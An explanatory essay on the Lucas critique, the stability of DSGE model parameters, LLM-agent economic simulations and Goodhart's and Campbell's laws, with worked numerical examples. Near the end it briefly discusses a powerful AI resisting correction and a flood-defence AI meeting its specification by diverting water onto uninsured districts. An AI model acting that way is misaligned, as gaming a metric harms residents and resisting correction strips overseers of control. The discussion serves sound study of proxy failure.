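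We can't learn θ(λ) from data on a single regime, since they cover people's behaviour under only one value of λ. The engineers in the flood-defence example faced the same problem, because they had records only from the human crews' years. Lucas used economic theory to predict behaviour under other values of λ. If we know what firms want and what equipment costs them, we can calculate how they would respond to a credit that no government has offered. In the 1973 study, he used differences between countries instead.

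His approach works only if people know the rule. If a government changes its policy through decisions that follow no announced pattern, people notice the change gradually and may at first mistake it for noise. θ then shifts in ways that economists can't predict. If the government changes a rule after open discussion, and people understand the new one, economists have some hope of forecasting their response. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react must take them "into their confidence".

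Lucas was careful not to claim that fixed rules produce better results than officials' judgement. A talented official might outperform any rule, but economists could not show this in advance, because they can only compare policies they can write down. Announcing a rule also does little good if people doubt the government will follow it.

Taylor recalls that the Lucas critique gave monetary economists the impression of a "mission impossible" and drew many of them away from research on monetary policy. But he considers it constructive, because it showed how to evaluate a policy rule when the model includes people's expectations.

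### Economists who had seen the problem before

Lucas wrote that his argument was implicit in the work of Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and John Muth (who had introduced rational expectations in 1961). He also credited two founders of econometrics, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, with anticipating most of his criticisms.

In *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) went back to earlier writings by Marschak and Tinbergen. In 1953, Marschak said that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including those the decisions themselves cause. But he expected few policies to cause such changes, and thought economists could work out the new structure from new data and their knowledge of the old one. Tinbergen also treated such changes as infrequent.

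The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had gone further in a 1938 criticism of Tinbergen's work. He called an equation *autonomous* if it would stay the same when other equations in the system changed. Only a system of highly autonomous equations can show what a new policy would do, and Frisch doubted that Tinbergen had found one.

Goutsmedt and colleagues conclude that Lucas's advice on how to build models was not new. They attribute its success partly to its association with rational expectations, which Lucas recommended as the solution, and partly to its apparent ability to explain the economic troubles of the 1970s. They seem right about the general principle, but Lucas also disagreed with his predecessors about how often the problem arises. Marschak and Tinbergen thought only unusual policies would change the structure of the economy, whereas Lucas argued that almost any change of policy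 would. His tax example suggested that the resulting error could be very large.

### Whether the critique explains the 1970s

American inflation reached 12% at the end of 1974, and unemployment rose to about 9% soon afterwards. According to the Phillips curve of the 1960s, the two should not have been high together. Lucas and Sargent blamed Keynesian models, which had implied that policymakers could get low unemployment by accepting some inflation. They pointed out that models from the late 1960s had predicted 4% unemployment with 4% inflation. They called the models' predictions wildly wrong and the models useless for guiding policy.

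Lucas wrote his paper before the worst of the stagflation (high inflation and unemployment together), so he could not have written it to explain that period. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, he presented the first draft in April 1973 and revised it in May, and the published text is essentially the same. The oil shock that preceded the worst of the stagflation began that October. The paper does mention, however, that the Phillips curve had already shifted in an "adverse" direction.

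In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues describe how Keynesian economists responded to the critique. Hardly any rejected its logic. Franco Modigliani said he accepted in principle that people react to policy, but objected to how Lucas and his allies applied the idea. Edmond Malinvaud thought Lucas's small examples showed a possibility that nobody had tested, and that people respond to a policy change only when it affects them directly.

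Alan Blinder reasoned that if people had changed how they form expectations, the relationship between current and past inflation should have changed too. He found no significant break in American data from 1955 to 1987. Robert Gordon and Stephen King found that the Federal Reserve changed how it managed the money supply in 1967, but found no corresponding break in the equation for inflation.

Olivier Blanchard studied a more dramatic change. In October 1979, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve began to target the money supply and sharply tightened policy. Blanchard found that the Phillips curve in one of the big commercial models stayed roughly the same until at least 1982. But the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates shifted, as Lucas would have predicted.

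Bennett McCallum objected that such tests assume people believed the new policy would last. If workers and firms doubted that Volcker would persist, they had no reason to expect lower inflation, and a stable Phillips curve would be consistent with the critique. This is fair, but it makes the critique hard to test on prices alone, because an unchanged equation can mean either that expectations matter little or that the government failed to convince people. Blanchard's result for interest rates suggests that people in the bond market, at least, had noticed the change.

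The Keynesians also had a rival explanation, that their models had failed in the 1970s mainly because they left out the supply of energy and food. Lawrence Klein reported that the Wharton model produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment after a change in government spending or taxes, but a rise in both after a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein simulated seven possible causes, including changes in monetary policy, in another large model, and only an energy crisis reproduced both high inflation and high unemployment.

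Eckstein's comparison is less decisive than it looks. If a simulation of a change in monetary policy leaves people's decision rules as they were, it can't show the effect Lucas had in mind. The comparison does show that an oil shock could have produced stagflation without any change in those rules. Blinder added that the major models fitted the 1970s better once economists included both supply shocks and expected inflation in the Phillips curve. Phelps and Friedman had called for including expected inflation in the 1960s, so economists partly conceded the point about expectations by adding it.

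At the end of 1981, Stanley Fischer wrote to Lucas that nobody he knew of had shown a connection between the critique and the models' bad forecasts for the early 1970s. In letters to Fischer the next year, Lucas distinguished the question of whether changes in θ are a serious problem for evaluating policy from the question of whether they had caused most of the forecast errors of the 1970s. He added that the models' other faults were no evidence against the critique. Both economists had a point, since oil prices could account for most of the errors even if the models also gave bad advice about a new policy. The argument was still going decades later, when *Lucas and Sargent revisited* (Cochrane, 2014) answered the economist Simon Wren-Lewis, who had questioned whether Lucas and Sargent were concerned with the models' empirical failure or with their method. Lucas and Sargent had written that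 whether a particular model's parameters are structural is an empirical question.

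## Whether models built on preferences and technology survive a change of policy

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a change of policy doesn't alter: what people want (their preferences), what firms can make from given inputs (their technology) and what each can afford. The economist assumes that the numbers describing these are structural parameters, and recalculates how people would behave under each policy.

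Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models describe a whole economy in terms of preferences and technology. "Dynamic" means that people plan over many periods, "stochastic" that random shocks hit the economy, and "general equilibrium" that prices adjust until everyone's plans are compatible. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published a forerunner in 1982 and wrote that "our structural parameters will be invariant to the policy rule selected". Sergi points out in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* that their model contained no policy and that they did not test the claim directly. Thirty years later, a Bank of Israel report described the way its DSGE model compares policies as "immune" to the Lucas critique.

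### Working out a saving rule for a new policy

A household that lives for two periods is enough to show the method. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, use a household of this kind, to which we can add a state pension. The household earns w when young and nothing when old, and its savings earn no interest. The government takes a tax T from the young and pays a pension B to the old. If the household saves s, it consumes

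c₁ = w − T − s when young, and c₂ = s + B when old

It chooses s to maximise log c₁ + β log c₂, where β is the weight it gives to old age. At the best choice, moving one more dollar from youth to old age brings no gain, so 1/c₁ = β/c₂. Substituting for c₁ and c₂ gives

s = [β(w − T) − B] / (1 + β)

Suppose w is 100 and there is no tax or pension. If an economist sees households saving 50, the formula implies β = 1. The government then introduces a tax of 20 and a pension of 20. A rule fitted to past behaviour, "households save half their take-home pay", predicts that they will save 40. The formula predicts that they will save 30 and still consume 50 in each period, because the pension replaces some of the saving.

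If households had saved half their pay out of habit, they would now save 40. Both rules fit the old data perfectly, so we can't use those data to determine which prediction is right. A full DSGE model also calculates how lower saving would affect wages and interest rates, but it still depends on the assumption that people choose according to the formula.

### Testing models across the change of 1979

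Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared a forward-looking model with a backward-looking one on American data from 1966 to 1997. Each model had an equation for inflation, an equation for output and a rule for how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output depend on what people expect for the next quarter. Other economists had derived its equations from optimising behaviour. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend only on past values. If Lucas's remedy works, the forward-looking equations should be more stable when the Federal Reserve changes its rule, as it did in October 1979.

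Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model twice, first keeping the numbers in the inflation and output equations the same throughout, then letting them change at the break. They then calculated the probability that the second fit would improve on the first by at least as much as it did if the numbers had not really changed. For the backward-looking model, this probability was 35%, so there was no sign of a change. For the simplest forward-looking model, it was less than one in a trillion. For a version with longer-lasting shocks, it was 0.15%, or 11% after correcting for the small sample.

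These results damage forward-looking models in general less than they seem to. The simplest version fitted badly from the start, and after 1979 its predictions of inflation tended to go down when actual inflation went up. The instability was entirely in the constant terms, which set the average levels of inflation and output. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming one, they found evidence that the backward-looking model was unstable too, with a break in 1983. Evidence this strong would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. Still, they seem right in their main conclusion that deriving an equation from optimising behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will be stable.

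The backward-looking model may have survived 1979 because people form expectations from past experience, or because the Federal Reserve's new rule was too similar to the old one to affect it. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would give us reason to trust the model after a more drastic change.

Other tests of the critique had mostly come out against it. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a quantitative review of such tests, concluded that support for it disappears once models of questionable design are discounted. Lindé's *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) offered another explanation for the missing evidence. He took a model economy in which the critique matters by construction and applied a standard test of whether the equations for people's behaviour shift when the policy rule does. In samples of realistic size, the test could not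 detect the shift.

A statistical test can miss a real change in a model's parameters. Suppose a change of policy lowers the slope of the Phillips curve from 0.8 to 0.6, and economists can estimate the slope before and after the change with a standard error of 0.15 each time. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.21, slightly more than the true change. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the change only about 16% of the time.

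The size of random shocks can also change between periods, which distorts stability tests. Sergi reports that when Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico allowed for this in 2010, they found instability in models without explicit foundations in individual behaviour. So a model may pass a stability test only because the test was weak.

### Firms that change prices more often when inflation rises

Many DSGE models contain numbers that describe neither preferences nor technology. A common assumption, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, gives every firm the same fixed chance of being able to choose a new price each quarter. This is a convenient way to make prices adjust slowly, but a government could easily affect how often firms revise their prices. If inflation is high, an old price quickly becomes unprofitable, so a firm has good reason to revise it sooner.

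Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez looked for such changes in 184 quarters of American data. They let one parameter drift at a time and assumed that people in the model take the drift into account. When they let the Federal Reserve's rule vary, its response to inflation rose sharply around 1980, as other economists had found. When they let the chance that a firm chooses a new price vary, the average time between choices shortened as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and lengthened as inflation fell. They concluded that the assumption of a fixed chance was probably wrong.

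Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, objected that letting one parameter drift at a time can attribute a change to the wrong parameter. When the price-setting parameter was free to move, the model held the Federal Reserve's rule constant. If the rule had actually changed, the model could fit the data only by changing how firms set prices. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let parameters drift one at a time because letting several drift together required too much computation.

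Cogley and Argia Sbordone had found the opposite by letting the long-run trend of inflation drift. They fitted their model to the behaviour of inflation in five years chosen for their very different monetary conditions, and a constant chance of choosing a new price was enough to fit all five. That chance implied that a typical price lasts about 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months other researchers had found in data on individual prices.

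Cogley's objection to the method is sound, but it leaves open whether price-setting changed in the United States over this period. Even if price-setting didn't change, the parameter would be structural only for the range of policies that Americans had experienced. A shopkeeper who keeps the same prices for four months when inflation is 3% or even 12% a year will not do so when prices double every month.

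Cogley also explains why parameters can drift even when people's preferences don't. If a model is exactly right, estimates from before and after a change of policy will both approach the true values, given enough data. If the model is wrong somewhere, the estimates approach whatever values make it fit the data best. A new policy changes the data, which may change the best-fitting values of all the parameters, including those labelled "preferences".

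### One household that stands for everybody

Many DSGE models replace millions of different households with a single representative one. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, tested whether such a model remains valid when policy changes. They simulated an economy of varied households that can't fully insure themselves against bad luck, and in which people either have a job or don't, with no choice of hours. They ran the simulation under several tax and spending policies, then fitted a representative-household model to the results of each. The estimated preferences of the representative household changed with the policy, even though the simulated households' own preferences stayed the same.

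Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person works if hourly pay after tax is above some personal minimum. A thousand people have a minimum between 14 and 15 dollars, but only a hundred have one between 10 and 11. A tax cut that raises take-home pay from 14 to 15 dollars leads a thousand people to start work, while one that raises it from 10 to 11 leads only a hundred to do so. An economist who treats the population as one household will find it very responsive to pay in the first case and much less responsive in the second. The "preference" this economist measures reflects how many people have a minimum close to current take-home pay, and that number changes with the tax rate.

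The later version of the study, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, reports that the resulting errors were large compared with the margins of uncertainty around the representative-household model's predictions. Someone relying on those margins would be far too confident. Because the economy was simulated, the study shows that aggregation can cause this problem, but not how large the problem is in any actual country.

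### When people see the change coming

The saving example assumed that households had never expected a pension. But rational people would have some idea of which policies the government might adopt, and would act on it in advance. According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that this makes Lucas and Sargent's method vulnerable to the logic of the Lucas critique. If people have beliefs about the next regime, they had already allowed for a possible "change of regime" under the old one.

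This can spoil the estimates as well as the forecast. Suppose that young households in the example pay no tax, but think there is a 50% chance that the government will introduce a pension of 20 by the time they are old, paid for by the next generation. With β = 1, they save about 46 instead of 50. An economist who assumes that they expect no pension will infer that β is about 0.85. When the government brings in the tax and the pension, the economist will predict savings of 26, but households will save 30. The forecast is wrong even though β has not changed, because the economist ignored what households believed about policy when estimating it.

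The size of this error depends on how likely people thought the change was. If they had put the chance of a pension at 1%, they would have saved 49.9, and the estimate of β would have been almost exactly right. The error is largest when people have debated the reform for years. This complicates Lucas's advice to change rules only after open discussion, because the discussion makes the last years of data from the old regime harder to interpret.

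Christopher Sims reached a similar view. A reader's comment on Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* quotes him as saying that the usual analysis imagines an unexpected change of rule that everyone then believes is permanent. He allowed that this might be a useful approximation for some policies, but thought it a mistake to treat every actual change of policy that way. In 1982, as Sergi recounts, Sims also argued that changing the rules is a very small part of what policymakers do. He said that most of their decisions are made within a regime people already understand, and that traditional models still worked well for those decisions.

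One reply is to include people's beliefs about policy changes in the model, as Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez did when they let people anticipate drift in the Federal Reserve's rule. This deals with the inconsistency, but the modeller has to know how likely people think each change is, and there are few past changes to learn from. Those beliefs can also change, for instance after an election.

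Grossman proposed modelling how policymakers choose, given their aims and constraints. An economist could then forecast that an ageing electorate will bring higher pensions and that households will save less in anticipation. This could improve forecasts, but it shifts attention from what a policy would do to why governments adopt it. A finance minister who asks whether to raise pensions wants to know what the increase would do. Grossman responds that such a model can include advice as one of the influences on the minister's choice.

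Another difficulty, the economist David Glasner argues in the blog post, is that economists estimate preferences and technology by assuming that the economy is in equilibrium. If the economy was closer to equilibrium in the years that supplied the data than in the years they want to forecast, the forecasts will be wrong even if nobody's preferences have changed.

### Interventions too small to change beliefs

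If most policy decisions are made within a known regime, economists may be able to predict their effects from past data without a theory of preferences. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed this idea in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003). A central bank's interest rate regularly differs a little from what its usual rule implies, and people are used to such surprises. An intervention is "modest" if it is similar enough to these surprises that people have no reason to think the rule has changed.

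Leeper and Zha compare the effect of a planned intervention with the effect that ordinary surprises typically have over the same period. They count the intervention as modest if the ratio is below about two. Suppose monthly surprises have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and each has the same effect on output. If a central bank adds a surprise of 0.1 points above its usual rule every month, these surprises total 0.1n after n months, while ordinary surprises, which partly cancel out, would typically total 0.2√n. The ratio is 0.5√n, which reaches two after 16 months, so even small surprises eventually look like a new policy if they continue in the same direction.

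Leeper and Zha found that interventions of the kind the Federal Reserve routinely considers are often modest, but can still noticeably affect the economy. Their method works only if economists can reliably separate the central bank's surprises from its normal responses to economic news, and if people judge the regime mainly by what the bank does. If the bank announces a new rule, even a tiny change in the interest rate could alter people's beliefs. The method also can't predict what would happen under a rule very different from the present one.

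### Building a new rule out of past surprises

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf studied larger changes in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023). They observe that in many models, the central bank's rule affects households and firms only through the interest rates they face now and expect to face later. If economists know how people responded to past surprises about current and future rates, they can combine those responses to reproduce the path of rates people would have expected under a different rule.

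Suppose that after a jump in oil prices, the central bank's current rule raises interest rates by 1 point this year and 1 point next year, and output falls by 1% this year. We want to know what would happen under a rule that raises rates by 2 points this year and not at all next year. Past data contain two kinds of surprise:

| Surprise | Rates this year | Rates next year | Output this year |
|---|---|---|---|
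| Immediate rise | +1 | +0.5 | −0.4% |
| News of a later rise | 0 | +1 | −0.2% |

The new path is 1 point higher than the old one this year and 1 point lower next year. We can produce this difference by adding one immediate rise and subtracting 1.5 times the news of a later rise. The predicted change in output this year is therefore −1 − 0.4 + (1.5 × 0.2) = −1.1%.

The news has to arrive at the same time as the oil shock. If the central bank instead surprised people again next year with a lower rate, they would not have expected that rate this year and would have spent differently. One type of surprise is therefore not generally enough. An exact answer for every rule would need a different surprise for each future date. Economists have reliable estimates of only a few, so McKay and Wolf also show how to find the best approximation from those.

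The result holds under two main conditions. The economy must respond roughly in proportion to the size of a shock, so that doubling the shock doubles its effects. The policy rule must also affect people only through the path of policy they expect. The bakers in Lucas's Phillips curve example violate the second condition, because their response to a price also depends on how variable inflation usually is. When both conditions hold, the method needs fewer assumptions about preferences than a fully specified DSGE model.

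### Economies of language-model agents

Some researchers now simulate economies by using large language models to generate each simulated person's decisions. They describe each person in a short biography instead of writing down a formula for preferences.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate up to a hundred workers, with incomes matched to American census data. The workers chose how many hours to work, while another language model, the planner, proposed tax rates to raise their welfare. When tax years were long enough for workers to adjust, the planner reached about 90% of the best attainable welfare. In one version, the workers voted each year on whether to replace the planner. Karten and colleagues claim that this "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the rules can evolve with the economy.

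The voting changes which taxes are in force, so it doesn't address Lucas's question of whether a model correctly predicts how people will respond to them. The simulation also lets workers choose their hours again after every tax change, which is more relevant. But they choose by trying to raise a score whose formula the researchers wrote, and prompts tell them whether more or less work improved it. Matching the census shows that the simulated workers earn realistic incomes, but two populations with identical incomes could respond very differently to a tax rise. The comparisons with an economist's tax formula and with actual US federal rates don't show whether the workers' responses are realistic either, because the same simulated workers respond in every case.

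Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, compared simulated responses with human ones. They put a hundred agents in a model of a lakeside town in Nepal and gave twenty of them, chosen at random, a cash grant. After about thirteen days of simulated time, the recipients had spent 3% to 4% of the money. They give 20% to 50% as the usual range for human households. The short period may explain some of the gap, since estimates for people usually cover months, and Taylor's estimate of initial spending from the 2008 tax rebates was similarly low.

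Other results are harder to explain that way. Between the runs with the fewest and the most tourists, arrivals rose twelvefold and business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages barely changed. The agents rarely used their ability to set prices, changing only about 0.3% of those on menus. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model with another, every outcome they measured changed, so the agents' responses depend on the choice of model and are not structural parameters of the town.

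A convincing test would simulate a policy whose effects on real people have already been measured, preferably one too recent to appear in the language model's training data. The study of the French epidemic came closer to this than the economic simulations did, but it covered only one country and a few weeks.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) train a language model to set interest rates, government spending and other policies, using simulated results from six economic models, most of them DSGE models. They state that these simulators are "not an oracle for the real economy", and expect that training on several will make the policies more robust without removing the errors in the models. Errors that the simulators share are the most worrying. At least two of the six assume that firms have a fixed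 chance of choosing a new price, but Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that this chance drifts with inflation. A policy could therefore do well in both models and still fail once real firms start revising their prices more often.

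## Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Governments often base policy on a single number that has moved together with what they care about, instead of modelling how the whole economy would respond. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been the most stable. By 1975 many of the relationships between measures of money and national income had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

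At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Some of that observation came from Britain, his own country. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes how Britain changed the way it managed money in 1971, with troublesome results.

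The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar idea independently. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which developed a paper he had presented in Hungary in 1974, he wrote about social indicators such as crime figures and test scores. Campbell's law is that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, police officers judged on burglary figures might corrupt the figures by recording burglaries as lost property, and might also corrupt policing itself by neglecting crimes that don't count towards them.

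The best-known wording of the idea is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from a 1997 article on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes. Goodhart's law is about the relationship between two quantities, and that relationship can collapse even if statisticians measure both perfectly. Strathern's version is about any measure, and it omits Goodhart's qualifier "tend to". Taken literally, her version is false, because a stopwatch still measures a runner's time accurately when the runner is aiming to finish in 40 minutes.

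### How the laws differ from the Lucas critique

Lucas was concerned with numbers that depend on people's expectations, whether or not anyone uses those numbers as targets. Goodhart's law applies only when someone uses a regularity for control. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is more general, because the authorities may change their behaviour too. Once they set a target, they want to be seen to meet it, so they may tolerate manipulation that helps them claim success. Under Campbell's law, the activity being measured can also get worse.

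A regularity can also collapse without any change in expectations. If someone turns a boiler up and down at random, the house is warmer when the boiler burns more gas. A good thermostat makes the boiler burn more gas only when the weather is colder, which keeps the rooms at 20 degrees. Gas use and room temperature are then no longer correlated, although gas still heats the house. A central bank that adjusted the money supply to keep spending perfectly steady would likewise remove the correlation between money and spending.

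### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, consider a regulator who can't measure a goal directly and uses a proxy instead. They distinguish four ways in which relying on the proxy can break its relationship with the goal:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest values of the proxy also selects for large errors.
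- *Extremal*: the relationship held over the range in which people observed it, but fails at extreme values.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- *Adversarial*: other people, who have goals of their own, exploit the regulator's use of the proxy.

As an example of the regressional variant, suppose a city uses test results to find its best schools. True quality varies between schools with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the tests add random error with a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 16 and 9, so quality accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the variance in results. If quality and error are both normally distributed, schools that score 10 points above the mean are truly better than the mean by 6.4 points on average, and the other 3.6 points are luck. The city will be disappointed if it expects the full 10 points, but it is still right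 to prefer such a school to one that scores 5 points above the mean, where the expected true difference is only 3.2 points.

Nobody in this example reacted to anything, and the result would be the same if the city had kept its search secret. The extremal and causal variants don't need human reactions either. Wind gets stronger with height, but the relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A company that builds many windmills in one area may slow the wind there enough to invalidate the model it used to choose the site. Only the adversarial variant requires people to react, so many failures attributed to Goodhart's law are not reflexive.

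Causal failures can involve people. When an AI runs flood gates well enough to keep the streets dry, residents may build on the flood plain. The AI's actions have then changed the relationship between how well it runs the gates and how much damage floods do, even though the residents aren't trying to exploit anyone's proxy.

The variants need different remedies. The city can correct for regressional error by multiplying each school's lead by 0.64, but that would not stop a teacher from changing the answers.

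### Money, test scores and law schools

In 1980 the British government set a target for sterling M3, a measure of money that included most bank deposits. The target for 1980–81 was growth of 7% to 11%, but M3 grew by nearly 20%. The next year's target was 6% to 10%, and M3 grew by about 13%. Inflation still fell from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983, so M3 was a poor guide to inflation.

Banks' reactions explain part of this. The Bank of England's "corset" scheme had penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and banks had responded by arranging credit in forms that were not included in M3. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and M3 jumped. But high interest rates also made deposits more attractive to savers, while a recession and a strong pound held prices down. The relationship might have weakened even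 if no bank had tried to avoid a control.

The evidence from Chicago's schools is more direct. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes whose test scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils shared unlikely strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. When the city retested suspected classes under supervision in 2002, their scores fell sharply, while scores in comparison classes did not.

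The damage depends on how the city uses the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of teachers cheat, that cheating adds a full grade to a class's apparent progress, and that honest results have a standard deviation of half a grade. Cheating then raises the city's average by only 0.05 of a grade. But more than half of the classes that beat the honest average by at least a full grade have a teacher who cheated. The scores would still show roughly how the city was doing, but they would be a bad way to award prizes.

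In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which ranked them partly by the median admission-test score of their full-time students. If five students have scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, the median is 160. Moving the two lowest scorers to a part-time course raises the full-time median to 165, although no student's score has changed. Schools also moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores, which changed who could afford to attend.

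Reputation surveys made up 40% of a law school's ranking, and earlier rankings could influence the people who answered them. Applicants also used the rankings, so a small difference that began as noise could change who applied. A ranking may therefore keep predicting where strong students will go while it distorts legal education, as Campbell's law suggests. Espeland and Sauder relied largely on interviews, which are good evidence of what schools did but not of how much their teaching improved or worsened.

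### Targets that improved real outcomes

Some targets do what their designers hope. In the 2000s, the English health service told hospitals to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target shortened waits for the affected patients by about 20 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more tests and admit more patients to the wards. Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%.

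Deaths were not the target and are hard to fake, so they are a good check on whether patients benefited. The estimate depends on how long patients would have waited without the target, which Gruber and colleagues had to infer. If the estimate is roughly right, distortion and real improvement can occur together. One likely reason is that long waits themselves harm patients, so almost any honest way of shortening them helps.

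Similarly, Britain has targeted inflation itself since 1992 instead of using the money supply as a proxy, and inflation stayed fairly close to the target for the first fifteen years. Shops could not earn bonuses by misreporting their prices to the statisticians.

A measure can also stay useful if its users know how people will manipulate it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data and then publishes it. Suppose a lender's rule adds β to an applicant's score for each unit of some reported fact. Exaggerating by a units gains the applicant βa and costs them ½ca², where c measures how hard it is to exaggerate. The best choice is

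a = β/c

which raises the score by β²/c. If β is 2 and c is 4, every applicant exaggerates by half a unit and gains one point. The lender can subtract a point from everyone's score and predict as accurately as before. Applicants still bear the cost of exaggerating, although it no longer gets them anything, because anyone who stopped would fall behind.

This applies Lucas's remedy to machine learning. Like strategic classification, it works only if the lender knows c. If exaggeration is twice as easy for some applicants (c = 2), they gain two points, so no single deduction is right for everyone.

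### How far to push an imperfect measure

Even if nobody manipulates a measure, pursuing it can divert resources from things it leaves out. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when this does more harm than good, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In one example, two things are worth having, in amounts x and y, and their total value is x + y. Limited resources require that

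2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

If x is how well a school teaches the tested subjects and y is how well it teaches everything else, the best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A head teacher who maximises x alone will reach x = 4.25 and y = 0. The total then falls from 6 to 4.25 for a school that started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for a school that started with 2 of each.

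Neth proves that maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now if some unmeasured feature matters so much that every achievable outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The school that started with 3 of each meets this condition, but the school that started with 2 does not. Targets are therefore more likely to help where performance is poor to begin with.

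The result has limits, several of which Neth acknowledges. It concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that more of any feature always uses up resources, so it doesn't cover a school where better reading lessons also improve students' history results. Neth suggests stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse, which is often practical in public policy if someone can tell when that happens.

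How selective to be also depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the goal, a measure loses its value only very slowly as selection gets stricter. But if extreme errors are common enough, stricter selection can do harm. Suppose a clerk mistakenly adds 50 points to the result of one of the city's 1,000 schools. The top hundred schools are still about 5.6 points better than average, but the top school is probably the one with the mistake, and on average it is no better than any other.

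El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for errors like these. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to be related to the goal. When both are normally distributed, the share of a school's measured lead that is real is

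(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is now their covariance. In the school example, a was 16, b was 9 and c was 0, which gives 0.64. As long as a is larger than b, the goal keeps rising as selection on the measure gets stricter, even though the two become less and less correlated among the schools selected. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign".

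The benign case can stop holding once people react to the measure. Suppose the weakest schools coach their pupils hardest for the test, so that b rises to 36 and c falls to −18. The share becomes −2/16, and a school that scores 8 points above average is now likely to be a point worse than average.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training general-purpose AI always optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that nobody can predict when further optimisation will become harmful. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, for instance by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

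Their premise about the breaking point is plausible, but it supports less than they claim. They treat harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default because the gap between proxy and goal can grow in so many directions, but the benign case shows that a gap doesn't always lead to harm. They also emphasise how common extreme errors are, yet in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, where the error depends on the goal, the goal declines faster when extreme errors are rarer. And if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a particular limit is below it. The argument is more persuasive where damage is irreversible. A city can retest suspicious classes and withdraw a prize, but Maier and colleagues fear that a powerful AI would resist correction, in which case Neth's advice to stop when things get worse would come too late.

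### Safety specifications that use a social indicator

A safety specification for a social outcome often refers to an official statistic. The specification for an AI that runs flood defences might require that, with probability at least 0.999, insurers record no more than 100 flooded homes in fifty years. A proof that the AI meets this requirement would cover insurers' records rather than actual flooding. The AI could meet it by diverting water towards a district where few people have insurance. Residents might also stop reporting small floods to keep their premiums down, and officials judged on the figure might record flood damage as burst pipes.

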